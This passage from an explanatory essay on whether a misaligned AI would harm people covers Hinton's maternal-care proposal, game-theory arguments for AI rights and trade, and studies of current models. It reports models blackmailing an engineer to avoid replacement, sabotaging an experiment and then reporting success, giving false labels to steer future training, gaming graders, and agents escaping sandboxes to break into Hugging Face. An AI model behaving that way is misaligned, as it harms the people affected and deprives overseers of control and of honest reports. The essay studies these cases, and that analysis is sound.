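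This version avoids part of Yudkowsky and Soares's objection, since care for the young is common among animals. But mothers' care evolved through natural selection, and Hinton does not expect AI to inherit it, so developers would have to build it in. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘We’re creating alien beings’* that Hinton calls AIs "alien beings", which is almost the opposite of Hanson's view.

According to Magdaleno (2026, *KI als Mutter*), he returned to the idea on 20 October 2026 at the Starmus festival in Tenerife, where he proposed a caring mother, rather than an obedient assistant, as the model for superintelligence. He said there that if developers fail to make AIs care about people, "we're toast" (quoted in EconoTimes, *2024 Nobel Laureate Geoffrey Hinton Says Future AI Must Protect People*). A month later he told Kennedy (2026, *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI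 ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*) that people were putting far too little effort into working out how to share the planet with a superintelligence.

At Starmus, Hinton asked whether care would last in an AI that could rewrite its own code. He had already given an answer in 2025, when he said that most mothers would not switch off their maternal instinct even to make life easier, because they know their child would suffer (Zhao, 2025). Bostrom uses the same reasoning to argue that an AI would want to keep its final goals. An agent judges any change to its goals by the goals it has now, so an AI that really cared about people would want to go on caring. But an AI with a flawed version of care, such as one that valued people's safety and gave no weight to their freedom, would resist correction just as firmly.

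LeCun called Hinton's proposal a simplified version of his own plan to build AI that can only pursue the objectives people give it, within guardrails (TechSpot's *Godfathers of AI Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun warn "maternal instincts"*). The two agree less than this suggests, because the AI LeCun describes sounds much more like the obedient assistant that Hinton rejects.

The philosopher Paul Thagard objects that human maternal care depends on chemistry and physiology that computers lack. TechCentral.ie adds that a machine could at best simulate caring, which would not guarantee how it behaved once its incentives changed. Whether the AI felt anything would matter little to the people it looked after, as long as it kept looking after them. The objection about incentives is more serious, and it can be tested on a small scale.

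In *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal*, Balogh (2026) describes such a test. He reasons that "before a machine can be a mother, it has to be a child", so one neural network, the mother, raises another, the child. They live in a simulated world where people get thirsty and someone must serve each request within two steps. The child can give a person water that may be poisoned, swap the water for clean water, or continue its own task, which earns it a reward.

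While the mother is present, she blocks harmful actions, and the child learns to score every action from 0 to 1 as she would. After she leaves, the child chooses the action it values most among those that score at least 0.5, if there are any. Suppose the water is poisoned and two steps remain. Handing over the water scores 0. Continuing its own task does no immediate harm but leaves too little time to help safely, so it scores 0.2. Swapping the water scores 1 and is the only action allowed.

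The cut-off protects people as the child's own rewards grow, because no reward is large enough to overcome a veto. If the child only multiplied each reward by the action's score, a task worth 100 would still count for 20 and beat a swap worth 3. In tests that included a second simulated world, about harmful speech, the protected networks caused no avoidable harm in 486 episodes.

Balogh defined harm by hand, in a world so simple that 27 kinds of situation covered everything that mattered. He proved that a learner whose objective and inputs ignore what happens to others will learn the same behaviour however harm is defined, so care has to come from outside. His guarantee holds only while the veto is safe from tampering. He has no general result on whether the child would choose to keep the veto, which is the part of Hinton's proposal that matters most for an AI able to rewrite its own code.

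Even an AI that kept its maternal care might not be good for people. *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI* (2026) discusses the worry that AI caregivers could spoil people and make them passive. It also argues that care is morally neutral, since drug cartels care about their operations. A baby can get its mother out of bed at night, but she decides where it lives, what it eats and whom it meets. Human parents normally give up this control as the child grows. Hinton's comparison includes no stage at which humanity grows up. People could therefore be safe and well fed but still lose the self-determination that Christiano fears a takeover would end.

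## The view that cooperation pays better than conflict

Trade could keep the peace between people and an AI that didn't care about them. A baker sells bread to customers he dislikes because he wants their money, and he would be poorer if they died. Some people expect a powerful AI to reason the same way. It would lose something by fighting people, and it might gain more by trading with them than by taking what they have.

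The most detailed version of this argument is *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026), in the Virginia Law Review. Peter Salib teaches law at the University of Houston, and Simon Goldstein teaches philosophy at the University of Hong Kong. They assume the AI is misaligned and think that, under present law, it and humanity would probably try to destroy each other. To prevent this, they propose giving AIs some of the legal rights that companies already have.

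### Why each side would attack

An AI system today is its developer's property. The developer can retrain or delete it at will, and the police and courts will side with the developer against anyone who interferes. Salib and Goldstein point out that a developer has good commercial reasons to delete even a partly misaligned AI, because a system that shares 40% of its owner's goals is worth much less than a replacement that shares 80%. This gives the AI a reason to resist, and also a reason to disable governments, since they would back the developer.

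They model this as a two-player game in which each side can attack the other or ignore it. For people, attacking means shutting the AI down or retraining it. For the AI, it means permanently removing people's power to interfere, because an AI that killed only one chief executive would soon face everyone else. Higher numbers mean better outcomes, and the AI's number comes first.

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore the AI |
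|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| AI ignores humans | 0 / 5,000 | 3,000 / 3,000 |

If the AI expects people to attack, it gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by ignoring them. If it expects them to leave it alone, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring them. Attacking is better in both cases, and people face the same choice. So both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although they could have had 3,000 each. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Neither side has to be hostile for this to happen, since neither gains anything from the other's suffering.

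Only the order of the payoffs matters, not their size. That order follows if a successful attack wins resources, fighting also destroys some, and striking first is better than being struck. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that other assumptions would produce a different game. They chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest kind of game to escape.

Threatening to punish the AI would not help, because it already expects to be deleted and has nothing more to lose. A law against deleting AIs might seem more promising. Developers could still make the AI work for them, but they would have to treat it a little better, which would make obedience worth 1,500 to the AI and 3,500 to people. The AI would prefer this to the 1,000 it gets from a war, and people would prefer it to the 3,000 they get from leaving the AI alone.

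This peace is fragile. If a successful attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, people would have only 3,999 to divide. They would need to give the AI more than 1,000 and keep more than 3,000, which adds up to more than they have. The AI would also have reason to doubt that the law would last, because people would have to give up whatever the law secures for the AI.

### Contracts instead of a treaty

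The obvious way to avoid conflict, a treaty in which each side promises not to attack, could not be enforced after a successful attack. Contracts work because courts can penalize whoever breaks them. If the AI overthrew humanity, no court would be left to hear the case, and perhaps no person to bring it. Nor could the AI bring a case if people had destroyed it.

Salib and Goldstein therefore propose many small contracts. An AI might design a vaccine in return for computing power, which it could use for its own goals. Without a court to enforce it, even this exchange is a prisoner's dilemma. In their example, an honest exchange is worth 3 to each side and no exchange is worth 1. A buyer who takes the goods and keeps the money gets 5, and the seller gets 0. If the seller can sue, the buyer has to pay and legal costs leave each side with 2, so both do better by dealing honestly and getting 3.

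For trade with humans to work, an AI would need three rights. It would need to be able to make contracts that courts enforce. It would need to own property, or its developer could take any computing power it earned. It would also need to be able to sue anyone who damaged it, or customers could threaten it instead of paying. Trade suffered without such protection when the Portuguese Inquisition confiscated the property of wealthy merchants of Jewish descent. Foreigners became reluctant to deal with Portuguese merchants who might be in prison when their debts fell due.

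A gain of 3 looks trivial beside 5,000. But an attack can succeed only once, and trade can go on indefinitely. After 1,667 honest exchanges, each side has gained 5,001. The game then looks like this:

| | Humans attack | Humans trade |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| AI trades | 0 / 5,000 | more than 5,000 each |

If each side expects the other to trade, it now does best by trading too.

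### How patient and how trusting the AI must be

Salib and Goldstein leave out the possibility that an AI cares less about later rewards. They say that including it would generally just mean more exchanges were needed, but this is true only of an extremely patient AI. Suppose an AI values each exchange at 99% of the one before. An endless series of exchanges worth 3 each is then worth only 300 to it, so it would rather have the 5,000. To prefer trade, it would have to value each exchange at more than 99.94% of the one before.

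Economic growth would make cooperation easier, since later exchanges would be worth more. Patience also favors cooperation here, whereas in Saklakov's model a patient AI had more to gain by revolting to escape shutdown.

An AI could also trade first and attack later. The calculation above assumes that an attacker ends up with 5,000 in total, however much it earned beforehand. The article's appendix makes the same assumption in a three-round version, in which each honest exchange is worth 4 and a successful attack is worth 10. Three exchanges bring in 12, more than an attack. But if the AI could keep its earnings, it could trade twice, attack in the last round and finish with 18. Salib and Goldstein accept that peace requires a game with no fixed last round. Trade therefore protects people only as long as the AI expects enough future trade.

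Trust matters too, because mutual attack is still a possible outcome in the second table. If the AI expects people to attack, it gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by trading. The trust it needs depends on how much trade is worth, as some further arithmetic on the same table shows:

| Value of trade to the AI | Chance that people will trade, above which the AI should trade |
|---|---|
| 5,100 | 91% |
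| 6,000 | 50% |
| 10,000 | 17% |

Salib and Goldstein recommend building trust by granting the rights early, while AIs are still easy to control. People would be giving up free labour, which would make their promise believable. But Salib and Goldstein also reassure readers that people would probably unite to override the rights if AIs did something terrible, and an AI that read this would have some reason to doubt the promise.

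### Why a better worker still hires a worse one

People can trade with AIs only if they have something to sell. At first they might sell resources, such as land or computers, but they can sell these only once. After that they would have to sell their work, and Salib and Goldstein think AIs will probably become better than people at every job AIs value. They argue that trade could continue even then because people could have a comparative advantage in some tasks, meaning that people would give up less than AIs would by doing them, even if AIs did them better.

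Suppose an AI and a town each need programs written and machines repaired, and each has two days. In one day the AI can write 10 programs or repair 10 machines, while the town can write 1 program or repair 5 machines. The AI is better at both tasks. But the AI gives up one program for each machine it repairs, while the town gives up only a fifth of a program.

Without trade, the town and the AI each spend one day on repairs and one on programs. With trade, the town spends both days on repairs and completes 10. It does five of these for the AI in exchange for two programs. The AI does its other five repairs in half a day and writes 15 programs in the remaining time.

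| | Without trade | With trade |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 10 programs, 10 repairs | 13 programs, 10 repairs |
| Town | 1 program, 5 repairs | 2 programs, 5 repairs |

Both have more programs than before, and neither has worked any longer.

The economist Noah Smith applied this idea to jobs in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024). In his example, a certain amount of computing power produces $1,000 of value if an AI uses it to see a patient for an hour, and $2,000 if the AI uses it for electrical engineering. A human doctor produces $200 in the same hour. The AI is five times better as a doctor, but using it as one means giving up $2,000 to gain $1,000, so the human should see the patient. Many technologists reply that computing power will become too cheap for this to matter. Smith answers that a richer world would also find more valuable uses for it, so using an AI for one task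 would always mean giving up another valuable use.

A similar analysis from Yale, reported in Fortune (2026), finds that if computing power and human skill are the only scarce resources, average wages rise after AI can do everything, though labour's share of the economy shrinks.

The word "only" matters because the argument requires a shortage that limits AIs but not people. Salib and Goldstein imagine an AI whose sole goal is to find prime numbers. If it is short of computer chips, using some to steer a repair robot means finding fewer primes, so it gains by hiring people, who do not run on chips, to look after its machines. But people do need energy. If the AI is short of energy instead, feeding and heating its workers uses up what it lacks, and it would do better to seize the world's power stations and "let humans starve in the dark".

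### The horses

The United States had about 26 million horses and mules around 1915 and about 3 million by 1960. Horses still had a comparative advantage in pulling things after the car arrived, but many were slaughtered.

Yudkowsky argues in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* that trade would not save people. The theory of comparative advantage assumes that every worker goes on existing, but it is not always profitable to give a horse enough hay to live on. He was answering people who think a superintelligence would leave the Earth alone because the solar system is so large. The Earth receives about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light. An AI that wanted all of that light would give up the same share by sparing the Earth as Bernard Arnault, the French businessman, would by giving away $77 of his $170 billion fortune. Arnault does not give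 $77 to everyone who wants it. Nor would he pay $77 for a biscuit he could buy for less elsewhere, even if it were worth $77 to him.

*Why comparative advantage does not help horses* points out that the theorem of comparative advantage compares trade with being left alone, so it applies only when each party is free to refuse. Horses never had that choice. If one party owns the other, or can take what it has, the weaker party's alternative to trade may be forced labour or death. The theorem also does not show that trade is the stronger party's most profitable option. For example, Europeans could gain from trading with Native Americans, but they could gain more by taking their land.

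Suppose the town's electricity could power a second AI just like the first. If the first AI seized that electricity, the two AIs could produce 20 programs and 20 repairs every two days, compared with the 13 programs and 10 repairs that the first AI gets through trade. The AI would bear the losses from the seizure only once, but it would get the extra output every two days.

*Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* concludes that comparative advantage gives an AI a reason to trade with people who already have some protection against robbery, but does not protect anyone who lacks it. If an AI could make vastly better use of those people's resources, it might try to seize them even with a 1 in 50,000 chance of success, unless it stood to lose a great deal by failing.

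Smith conceded an exception of this kind in 2024, and he put it at the top when he republished the article two years later. If AI's owners can turn energy and land into ever more AI, they may bid up prices until people cannot afford food. He compares this to the Colorado River, where farming businesses use most of the water and nearby households sometimes run short. He expects governments to tax AI's owners or restrict data centres before people starve. He also thinks energy is unlikely to be the only limit on AI, because chip factories are so expensive.

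Who owns the energy matters as much as its price. If the town owned its power station and could live without the electricity, the AI could buy that electricity for, say, four programs and six repairs every two days. Both would be better off than when they traded work. But a tenant who owned nothing except the ability to repair machines would lose a job and gain nothing. Smith assumes that people own the AIs and receive their profits, and he worries that AIs might one day demand ownership for themselves. Salib and Goldstein want the law to let AIs own property.

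The horse objection casts doubt on one number in their article's model, the 3 that each side gains from every exchange. If people's work became worth less to an AI than the land and energy they lived on, that gain would disappear, and no number of exchanges would bring the total to 5,000. The objection does not refute the model itself, because the model's tables compare trade with attack, not with being left alone.

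### Wolves, monkeys and jellyfish

Other optimists rely on nature and history, where rivals with different goals often coexist. Some settle into mutualism, a relationship that leaves both parties better off. In Ethiopia, gelada monkeys let wolves walk among their young. The wolves leave the young alone and hunt rodents, which are easier to catch among the monkeys. People protect bees, despite their stings, because bees pollinate crops. Salib and Goldstein mention the small fish that swim safely into predators' mouths to clean their teeth.

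Other rivals avoid each other. A swimmer who sees a jellyfish swims somewhere else because that is much easier than exterminating jellyfish. Competing companies, and even criminal gangs, often find it cheaper to look for new customers than to fight over existing ones. In most cases, though, the stronger party is indifferent to the weaker one. People rarely think about plankton, for example, and plankton have mostly survived.

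Optimists conclude from such cases that only a small share of dealings between unlike creatures end in catastrophe. They add that greater ability need not make catastrophe more common, because an AI clever enough to exterminate people easily would also be clever enough to find easy ways to avoid them or work with them.

The examples are real, but the sample is biased towards peaceful cases. Most pairs of species hardly compete, so the number of species that people ignore is weak evidence of how they treat those whose food or land they want. Examples from living nature also leave out species that have already been driven extinct. When people reached New Zealand in about 1300, it had nine species of moa, large flightless birds that were good to eat. All nine were extinct within about two centuries. Wild mammals now make up about 4% of the weight of all the mammals on Earth, and nearly all the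 rest is people and their livestock.

The claim about ability has a similar weakness. Greater intelligence may make both killing and coexistence easier, but the stronger party has to kill its neighbours only once, whereas coexistence means giving up land and energy to them every year. People also coexist with jellyfish partly because nobody knows how to get rid of them.

Even the monkeys do not rely only on the wolves' self-interest. Researchers saw a wolf seize a young gelada. The adults attacked the wolf until it dropped the infant, then drove it off and would not let it return. A wolf that breaks the arrangement loses its hunting ground, much as a buyer who cheats loses in court. People would need a similar way to shut out an AI that cheated.

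Mutualism can also be bad for the weaker party. More than 20 billion chickens are alive because people eat them and their eggs. The species has done very well out of this, but it may still be bad for a hen kept in a cage.

### Trade and war between states

States resemble the players in the model more closely than wolves do, because they can make agreements and plan attacks. Salib and Goldstein cite several studies finding that states fight less when their economies depend more on each other. They also cite a 1999 review by Katherine Barbieri and Gerald Schneider, which found about twice as many studies linking trade with peace as studies finding the opposite. The research is therefore divided, and a count of studies does not show which were done well. A correlation also does not show that trade causes peace, since countries trade more when they expect no war.

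Saumitra Jha and Moses Shayo tested for a causal effect by giving randomly chosen Israelis the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares. These people became more likely to vote for parties that favoured peace. The experiment did not test whether share trading made war less likely, but the result suggests that a stake in the other side's prosperity can change minds even among people who have lived with a conflict for years.

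In another study, Jha found less religious violence today in Indian towns where Hindus and Muslims had long traded with each other. He traced this to each community offering services that the other could not easily copy. Muslim merchants, for example, had connections across the Indian Ocean that Hindu merchants could not have acquired by driving them out. People would be in a much weaker position with an AI that could copy anything they did.

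Trade does not rule out war. In 1913 Britain bought more German exports than any other country, and the two were at war the following year. The economists Philippe Martin, Thierry Mayer and Mathias Thoenig found that trade between two countries made war between them less likely, but trade with the rest of the world made it more likely, because each then depended less on the other. An AI that could trade with many other AIs might likewise care less about losing its human customers.

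Most of this research also concerns states that could not easily wipe each other out. Native Americans traded furs and deerskins with Europeans for about two centuries, and their shell beads were once legal money in Massachusetts. They still lost most of their land, sometimes through trade. In 1773 the Creek and Cherokee gave up about two million acres in Georgia to clear their debts to traders.

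### Whether rights would make AIs more dangerous

Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that trade would not restrain every AI. An AI would have no reason to trade with people if it could defeat them with almost no losses and had no use for their work. If the first AIs that people consider for rights are already that powerful, they write, "We are dead either way." They expect this point to come late, because the AI would have to win so quickly that people had no time even to destroy the things it wanted. Whether people could keep any leverage over such an AI is a separate question from whether trade would be worthwhile before it existed.

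Rights might also help to create an AI of this kind. An AI that can own property could save money and spend it on weapons or on making itself more intelligent. They reply that rights matter mainly for AIs that are strong enough to threaten people but still need them, and make little difference for weaker AIs and none for stronger ones. In their model, conflict with the AIs in the middle group is practically certain without rights, so rights cannot make it more likely. At worst, rights delay the war, and it then goes worse for people.

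This reply depends heavily on conflict being almost certain without rights. Suppose that war is certain without rights and people would lose it half the time, and that with rights there would be a 40% chance of a later war against an AI that had grown too strong to beat. Granting rights would then cut people's chance of defeat from 50% to 40%. But if the chance of war without rights were only 30%, people's chance of defeat without rights would be 15%, and granting them would raise it to 40%. Anyone who thinks the first table is too pessimistic about the present therefore has less reason to support granting rights.

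Salib and Goldstein would attach duties to the rights. The law could forbid AIs to improve their own abilities without human oversight or to buy weapons or political influence, and could require them to record how they use computing power. An AI with property would have something to lose if it disobeyed. Fines would have to depend on how much an offence helped the AI escape control, because the offence might do no immediate harm. Salib and Goldstein would also deny AIs any right to copy themselves freely, since an AI with millions of cooperating copies might no longer gain by keeping the peace.

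They also want people to become more dangerous to attack. An off switch that worked only some of the time would still make a revolt riskier. So would a system that crippled advanced chip production if AIs ever took over, since losing that production would hurt AIs much more than people. But an AI planning a revolt would have good reason to disable both first.

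## What present AI systems show about hostile or conflicting aims

No AI has yet tried to overthrow anyone, so evidence about what AIs would do comes from smaller incidents. In experiments, language models have blackmailed engineers, secretly sabotaged research and said that AI should enslave people. In July 2026, some language models broke into a real company's computers.

These episodes are evidence of different things, though news reports tend to treat them all as AI turning on people. A system may produce hostile words without any tendency to act on them. A model that blackmails an engineer to avoid being replaced harms him as a means to that end, and would have no reason to threaten him if he cancelled the replacement. Other damage is a side effect, as when, before the July break-in, OpenAI's agents used a shared server so heavily that it stopped working.

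### Hostile answers after training on bad code

In early 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues took language models that already behaved as helpful assistants and fine-tuned them, or trained them a little further, on a small set of 6,000 examples. In these examples, an assistant supplied computer code with security holes without mentioning them. None of the examples was about power or AI, but the models began to give alarming answers to everyday questions. Kwon, in *Emergent Misalignment*, quotes one from the version of the study that *Nature* published in January 2026: "Humans should be enslaved by AI."

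On eight chosen questions, the fine-tuned GPT-4o gave answers of this kind about a fifth of the time, and the original GPT-4o never did. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and an open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. It did not appear in models trained on secure code or on insecure code presented as educational.

The educational examples are a useful comparison because their code was just as insecure. An assistant that puts security holes in a beginner's program is careless or malicious, while one that writes them for a computer security class is neither. The models seem to have learned what sort of character would give such answers, and to have kept acting as that character on other subjects.

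Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, also found the effect in models trained by reinforcement learning. They compared activity inside the models before and after training and found patterns that corresponded to personas. A "toxic" persona had the most influence on the hostile answers. Training on a few hundred harmless examples brought a model back to normal.

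In 80,000 Hours' *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*, Evans, whose group discovered the effect, compares such a pattern to a knob that turns evil up or down. A model that has learned to predict a villain's lines can therefore start to speak and act like one when nobody has asked it to. Evans describes a model whose training at Anthropic had taught it to cheat on coding tasks. When researchers used it on real code for safety research, it tried to sabotage the work.

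Some researchers doubt that the hostile answers reveal much about malice. *Position* (2026) describes fine-tuning models on harmless statements of taste, then asking each model Betley's eight questions 150 times. Among coherent answers, 5.9% (54 of 918) counted as misaligned after training on aesthetic tastes and 4.5% (47 of 1,039) after training on scatological tastes. Another group had measured 4.0% after training on deliberately harmful code. A rate of a few per cent may therefore show only that fine-tuning has destabilised a model. That explanation works less well for GPT-4o, which gave misaligned answers a fifth of the time after one kind of training and almost never after the comparison kinds.

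The change may also be shallow. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) initially found that a handful of good examples erased the misalignment almost at once, but later traced most of this effect to a difference in answer length in the training data. With the lengths evened out, the same model could be made misaligned, then aligned, then misaligned again. A system that held firmly to a hostile aim would presumably be harder to realign.

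Newer models may be less susceptible to the effect. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) ranks eight downloadable models by susceptibility. The two most recent, Gemma 4-31B and Qwen3.8-27B, rank lowest, though susceptibility does not fall steadily with release date. All eight became less coherent after the training. Two also lost more than five percentage points of capability, so some of their bad answers may reflect damage rather than a change of character.

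### Harmless-looking text and stories about AI

Developers use automatic screens to keep harmful examples out of training data. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's October 2026 test of such a screen. The researchers had Claude produce training examples that would leave a small experimental model misaligned but still get past a monitor much like the company's own. They let Claude practise against the monitor, and it succeeded after enough attempts. This shows that a model could acquire bad tendencies from text that the monitor did not flag. It is not evidence of Claude's own aims, because Claude was following instructions.

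*Knowingly Wrong* (2026) describes misalignment that arose from training text with nothing harmful in it. The researchers trained models on false statements about seven factual matters, including Brexit. One type of training, in which the model went against what it already believed, made it misaligned, and another type did not. Two automatic screens could not tell the types apart. They flagged at most 2.25% of the examples in any false-fact set, but 76% and 96% of the examples of bad medical advice.

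Some people worry that decades of stories about murderous machines, from *R.U.R.* onwards, could teach AI to behave like those machines. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues ran the first controlled test of this idea. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and varied how much of the training text was about well-behaved or badly behaved AI. Extra documents about misaligned AI made the models behave noticeably worse. Extra documents about aligned AI reduced their misalignment score from 45% to 9%. Later training as an assistant weakened both effects but did not remove them.

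These models were small and the documents were synthetic, so the experiment doesn't measure how *The Terminator* affected GPT-6. It also isn't a good reason to stop writing about the dangers of AI. Tice and colleagues recommend that developers pay attention to alignment from the first stage of training, and developers can add examples of AI behaving well without asking novelists to change what they write.

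### Blackmail in a fictional company

The best-known tests of whether AI would harm people as a means to an end are Anthropic's 2025 "Agentic Misalignment" experiments. beSpacific's *Agentic Misalignment* reprints the main points. The researchers placed 16 leading models from several developers in fictional companies, where the models could access sensitive information and send emails. They gave each model a harmless business goal, then information that either a newer model would replace it or the company's new direction conflicted with that goal.

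In the scenario that attracted the most attention, emails showed that the engineer in charge of replacing the model was having an affair. According to Anthropic's own report on the model, which Willison quotes in *Agentic Misalignment*, Claude Opus 4 would "often attempt to blackmail the engineer". In the study's main version, Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash attempted blackmail in 96% of runs, and GPT-4.1 in 80%. Models hardly ever misbehaved when there was no threat of replacement and no conflict of goals.

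Nobody had told the models to value their own survival, but staying in service helped them reach the goals they had, as instrumental convergence would predict. The comparison is also evidence against hostility, since a model that wanted to hurt the engineer could have exposed his affair even if he had not threatened to replace it.

Critics object that the test scenarios were contrived. A commenter in *Apollo Research did not find any instances of egregious misalignment* argues that many of the most alarming failures depend on "dirty or dissonant setups" that do not obviously resemble ordinary use. A shutdown notice that arrives alongside evidence of an affair resembles the opening of a thriller, and a model trained on thrillers may respond by continuing the plot.

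Anthropic's later research largely supports this explanation. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) suggests that Claude took the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and defaulted to how AIs behave in such stories. Nearly all of its safety training at the time consisted of conversations, and almost none covered using tools on its own. In a related test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved much worse when the AI in the scene had a name other than Claude, though it still misbehaved often under its own name.

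A 2025 result is some evidence against the idea that the models were performing for their testers. Claude Opus 4 sometimes stated whether it thought the situation was real. It blackmailed the engineer in 55% of the runs in which it judged the scene real and 6.5% of those in which it judged it a test. This does not rule out role-play, because a model can call a scene real while playing a role in it, and a model that recognises a test may behave well to pass it.

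Because of this objection, the 96% rate can't be treated as a forecast of how often an office assistant will blackmail someone. But the objection is less reassuring about the harm, because a threatening email affects the engineer who receives it in the same way whether or not the AI was playing a role.

In a real case from early 2026, an AI agent called MJ Rathbun published a personal attack on a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a popular program for drawing charts, after he rejected its contribution. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes the attack, which looks like revenge, as an attempt to coerce him into changing his decision. If so, the harm was a means to an end, as it was in the blackmail.

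### What newer models do

Anthropic has greatly reduced blackmail in its own models, and the methods that worked provide some evidence about the cause. Kutasov and colleagues first trained a model on about 10,000 examples in which an assistant resisted temptations much like those in the tests. The model's rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant in the examples also reasoned about its values, the rate fell to about 3%, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much text. Training on conversations in which the assistant advised people on their own ethical dilemmas worked as well as the larger set, with about a twenty-eighth of the text.

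Fiction about admirable AIs, together with documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, also reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. That fits the view that the model had been copying a character.

A model can score well on a well-known test and still behave badly elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 4.5 trained on scenes resembling the blackmail test, and its blackmail rate fell to near zero. But in situations very different from those scenes, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not trained on them.

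Lynch and colleagues looked for new failures in models from six companies. In one simulation, a model worked for an AI laboratory on an experiment that would remove another model's ability to report on that model's internal states. According to the records the first model could read, it had already objected and its manager had overruled it. The table gives results for some of the models, with 20 runs each.

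| Model | Interfered secretly | Interfered and admitted it | Did not interfere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11 | 8 | 1 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1 | 10 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 13 | 7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 | 7 | 13 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 5 | 15 |

In the clearest case, Gemini altered the experiment so that the experiment did nothing, then reported success. It disclosed this only when the manager asked direct questions. The researchers warn against ranking models by these figures because they had adjusted the scenario while testing it on Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. In 12 of its 20 runs, Gemini wrote that it might be in a test. It interfered secretly in seven of those 12 runs and in four of the other eight, so these remarks do not explain much of the interference.

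A second experiment is better evidence about motive, because the researchers changed only the consequences of the model's answer. Models read records in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused an instruction, such as helping with a system to monitor citizens, and had to label whether Sonnet had complied. The correct label was always "non-compliant". In one version, the researchers told the models that developers would use records with this label to train future models not to refuse such instructions. In that version, Claude Mythos Preview gave the false label in 85.6% of 90 attempts.

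When the researchers reversed the consequence, so that a false label would discourage refusals, its rate fell to 16.7%, and Claude Opus 4.8's fell from 74.4% to 3.3%. Models from other companies gave far fewer false labels, but the records bore on Claude models' values, so the other models may have had less incentive to cheat. When they could decline to answer, most Claude models usually did, but Sonnet 4.6 still gave the false label 26.7% of the time.

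Here the model's aim did conflict with its operator's, and the model deceived the operator to pursue it. But the aim was to preserve a refusal to spy on people, which is hard to call hostile. The model was also trying to influence how later models turned out, much as Bostrom expects an AI to protect its goals. That would be a serious problem if a model's idea of good behaviour were mistaken, because the people trying to correct it would be relying on false labels.

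Some of the worst results in the same study involved no conflict between the AI and its user. In one scenario, the bad motive came from the user, a fictional company founder who asked for help hiding from investors a $35,000 payment to himself. DeepSeek V4 tampered with the company's records in all 20 runs, Grok 4.3 in 19, and Claude Opus 4.8 in one.

Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) reports that the model did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests built to tempt it, though in rare cases during training it tried to game its grading.

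The same release gives a reason for caution about evidence of motive, much of which comes from the reasoning that models write out before they act. In a small training run that was not part of any product, Google had accidentally penalised a model for what it wrote in this reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results. Words about cheating became 61% less common, but signs of cheating in the model's solutions rose by 26%, and the share of cheating that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a similar run without the penalty, mentions of cheating stayed about the same. Reasoning that shows no sign of bad intentions is therefore weak evidence of good ones if training has rewarded the model for writing that way.

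### OpenAI's agents in the summer of 2026

OpenAI's agents caused real damage in 2026, so the evidence is not limited to laboratory scenarios, which can always be called contrived. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work alone for very long periods. Its users told it to post some results only on the company's internal chat, but the task instructions called for publishing them on a public website. The model spent an hour finding a way out of its closed environment to publish them there. Earlier models had given up at that point. OpenAI paused access and later restored it with closer monitoring.

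The break-in at Hugging Face began with tests of hacking skill. Each agent was supposed to work alone, without the internet, on a puzzle with a hidden answer. The 898 puzzles included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and investigators later found that some were impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents stuck on such puzzles found ways to reach the internet and to leave each other messages. They then broke into Hugging Face's servers and took some private data.

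Three outsiders, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, spent six days at OpenAI examining what happened. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), counts about 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. The report concludes that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it.

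Hugging Face reached much the same conclusion about its intruders. The security company ZeroPath quotes it as calling the entire break-in "an attempt to cheat the evaluation". So the victim, the developer and the outside investigators agree about the basic motive. The investigators relied heavily on AI to read the enormous record, and OpenAI could redact their report. They said OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, apart from redactions marked in the report.

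The agents did not attack Hugging Face out of dislike, and they would have left it alone if they had known the attack was useless. Most already had the right answer, and the scorer did not make the extra check they feared, so continuing for days did not raise their scores. Their persistence may be more worrying than careful calculation would have been, because the threat of punishment is less likely to deter an agent that misjudges what it stands to gain.

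Nobody had asked the agents to attack another company, contrary to LeCun's remark that they were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do". Some wrote that the attack was probably unauthorised, then went ahead. One paused over that worry, but continued when another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Training had made them tend to pursue high scores in ways their makers had not intended, as Christiano fears. OpenAI found that elaborate cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model, and that the training had rewarded it.

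There is also some evidence of instrumental convergence. Some agents stopped working on their own puzzles and collected passwords, access and information that might help the group. Others refused to take part, and one called the attack "clearly unethical". Some took destructive steps to stop the transfer of private data.

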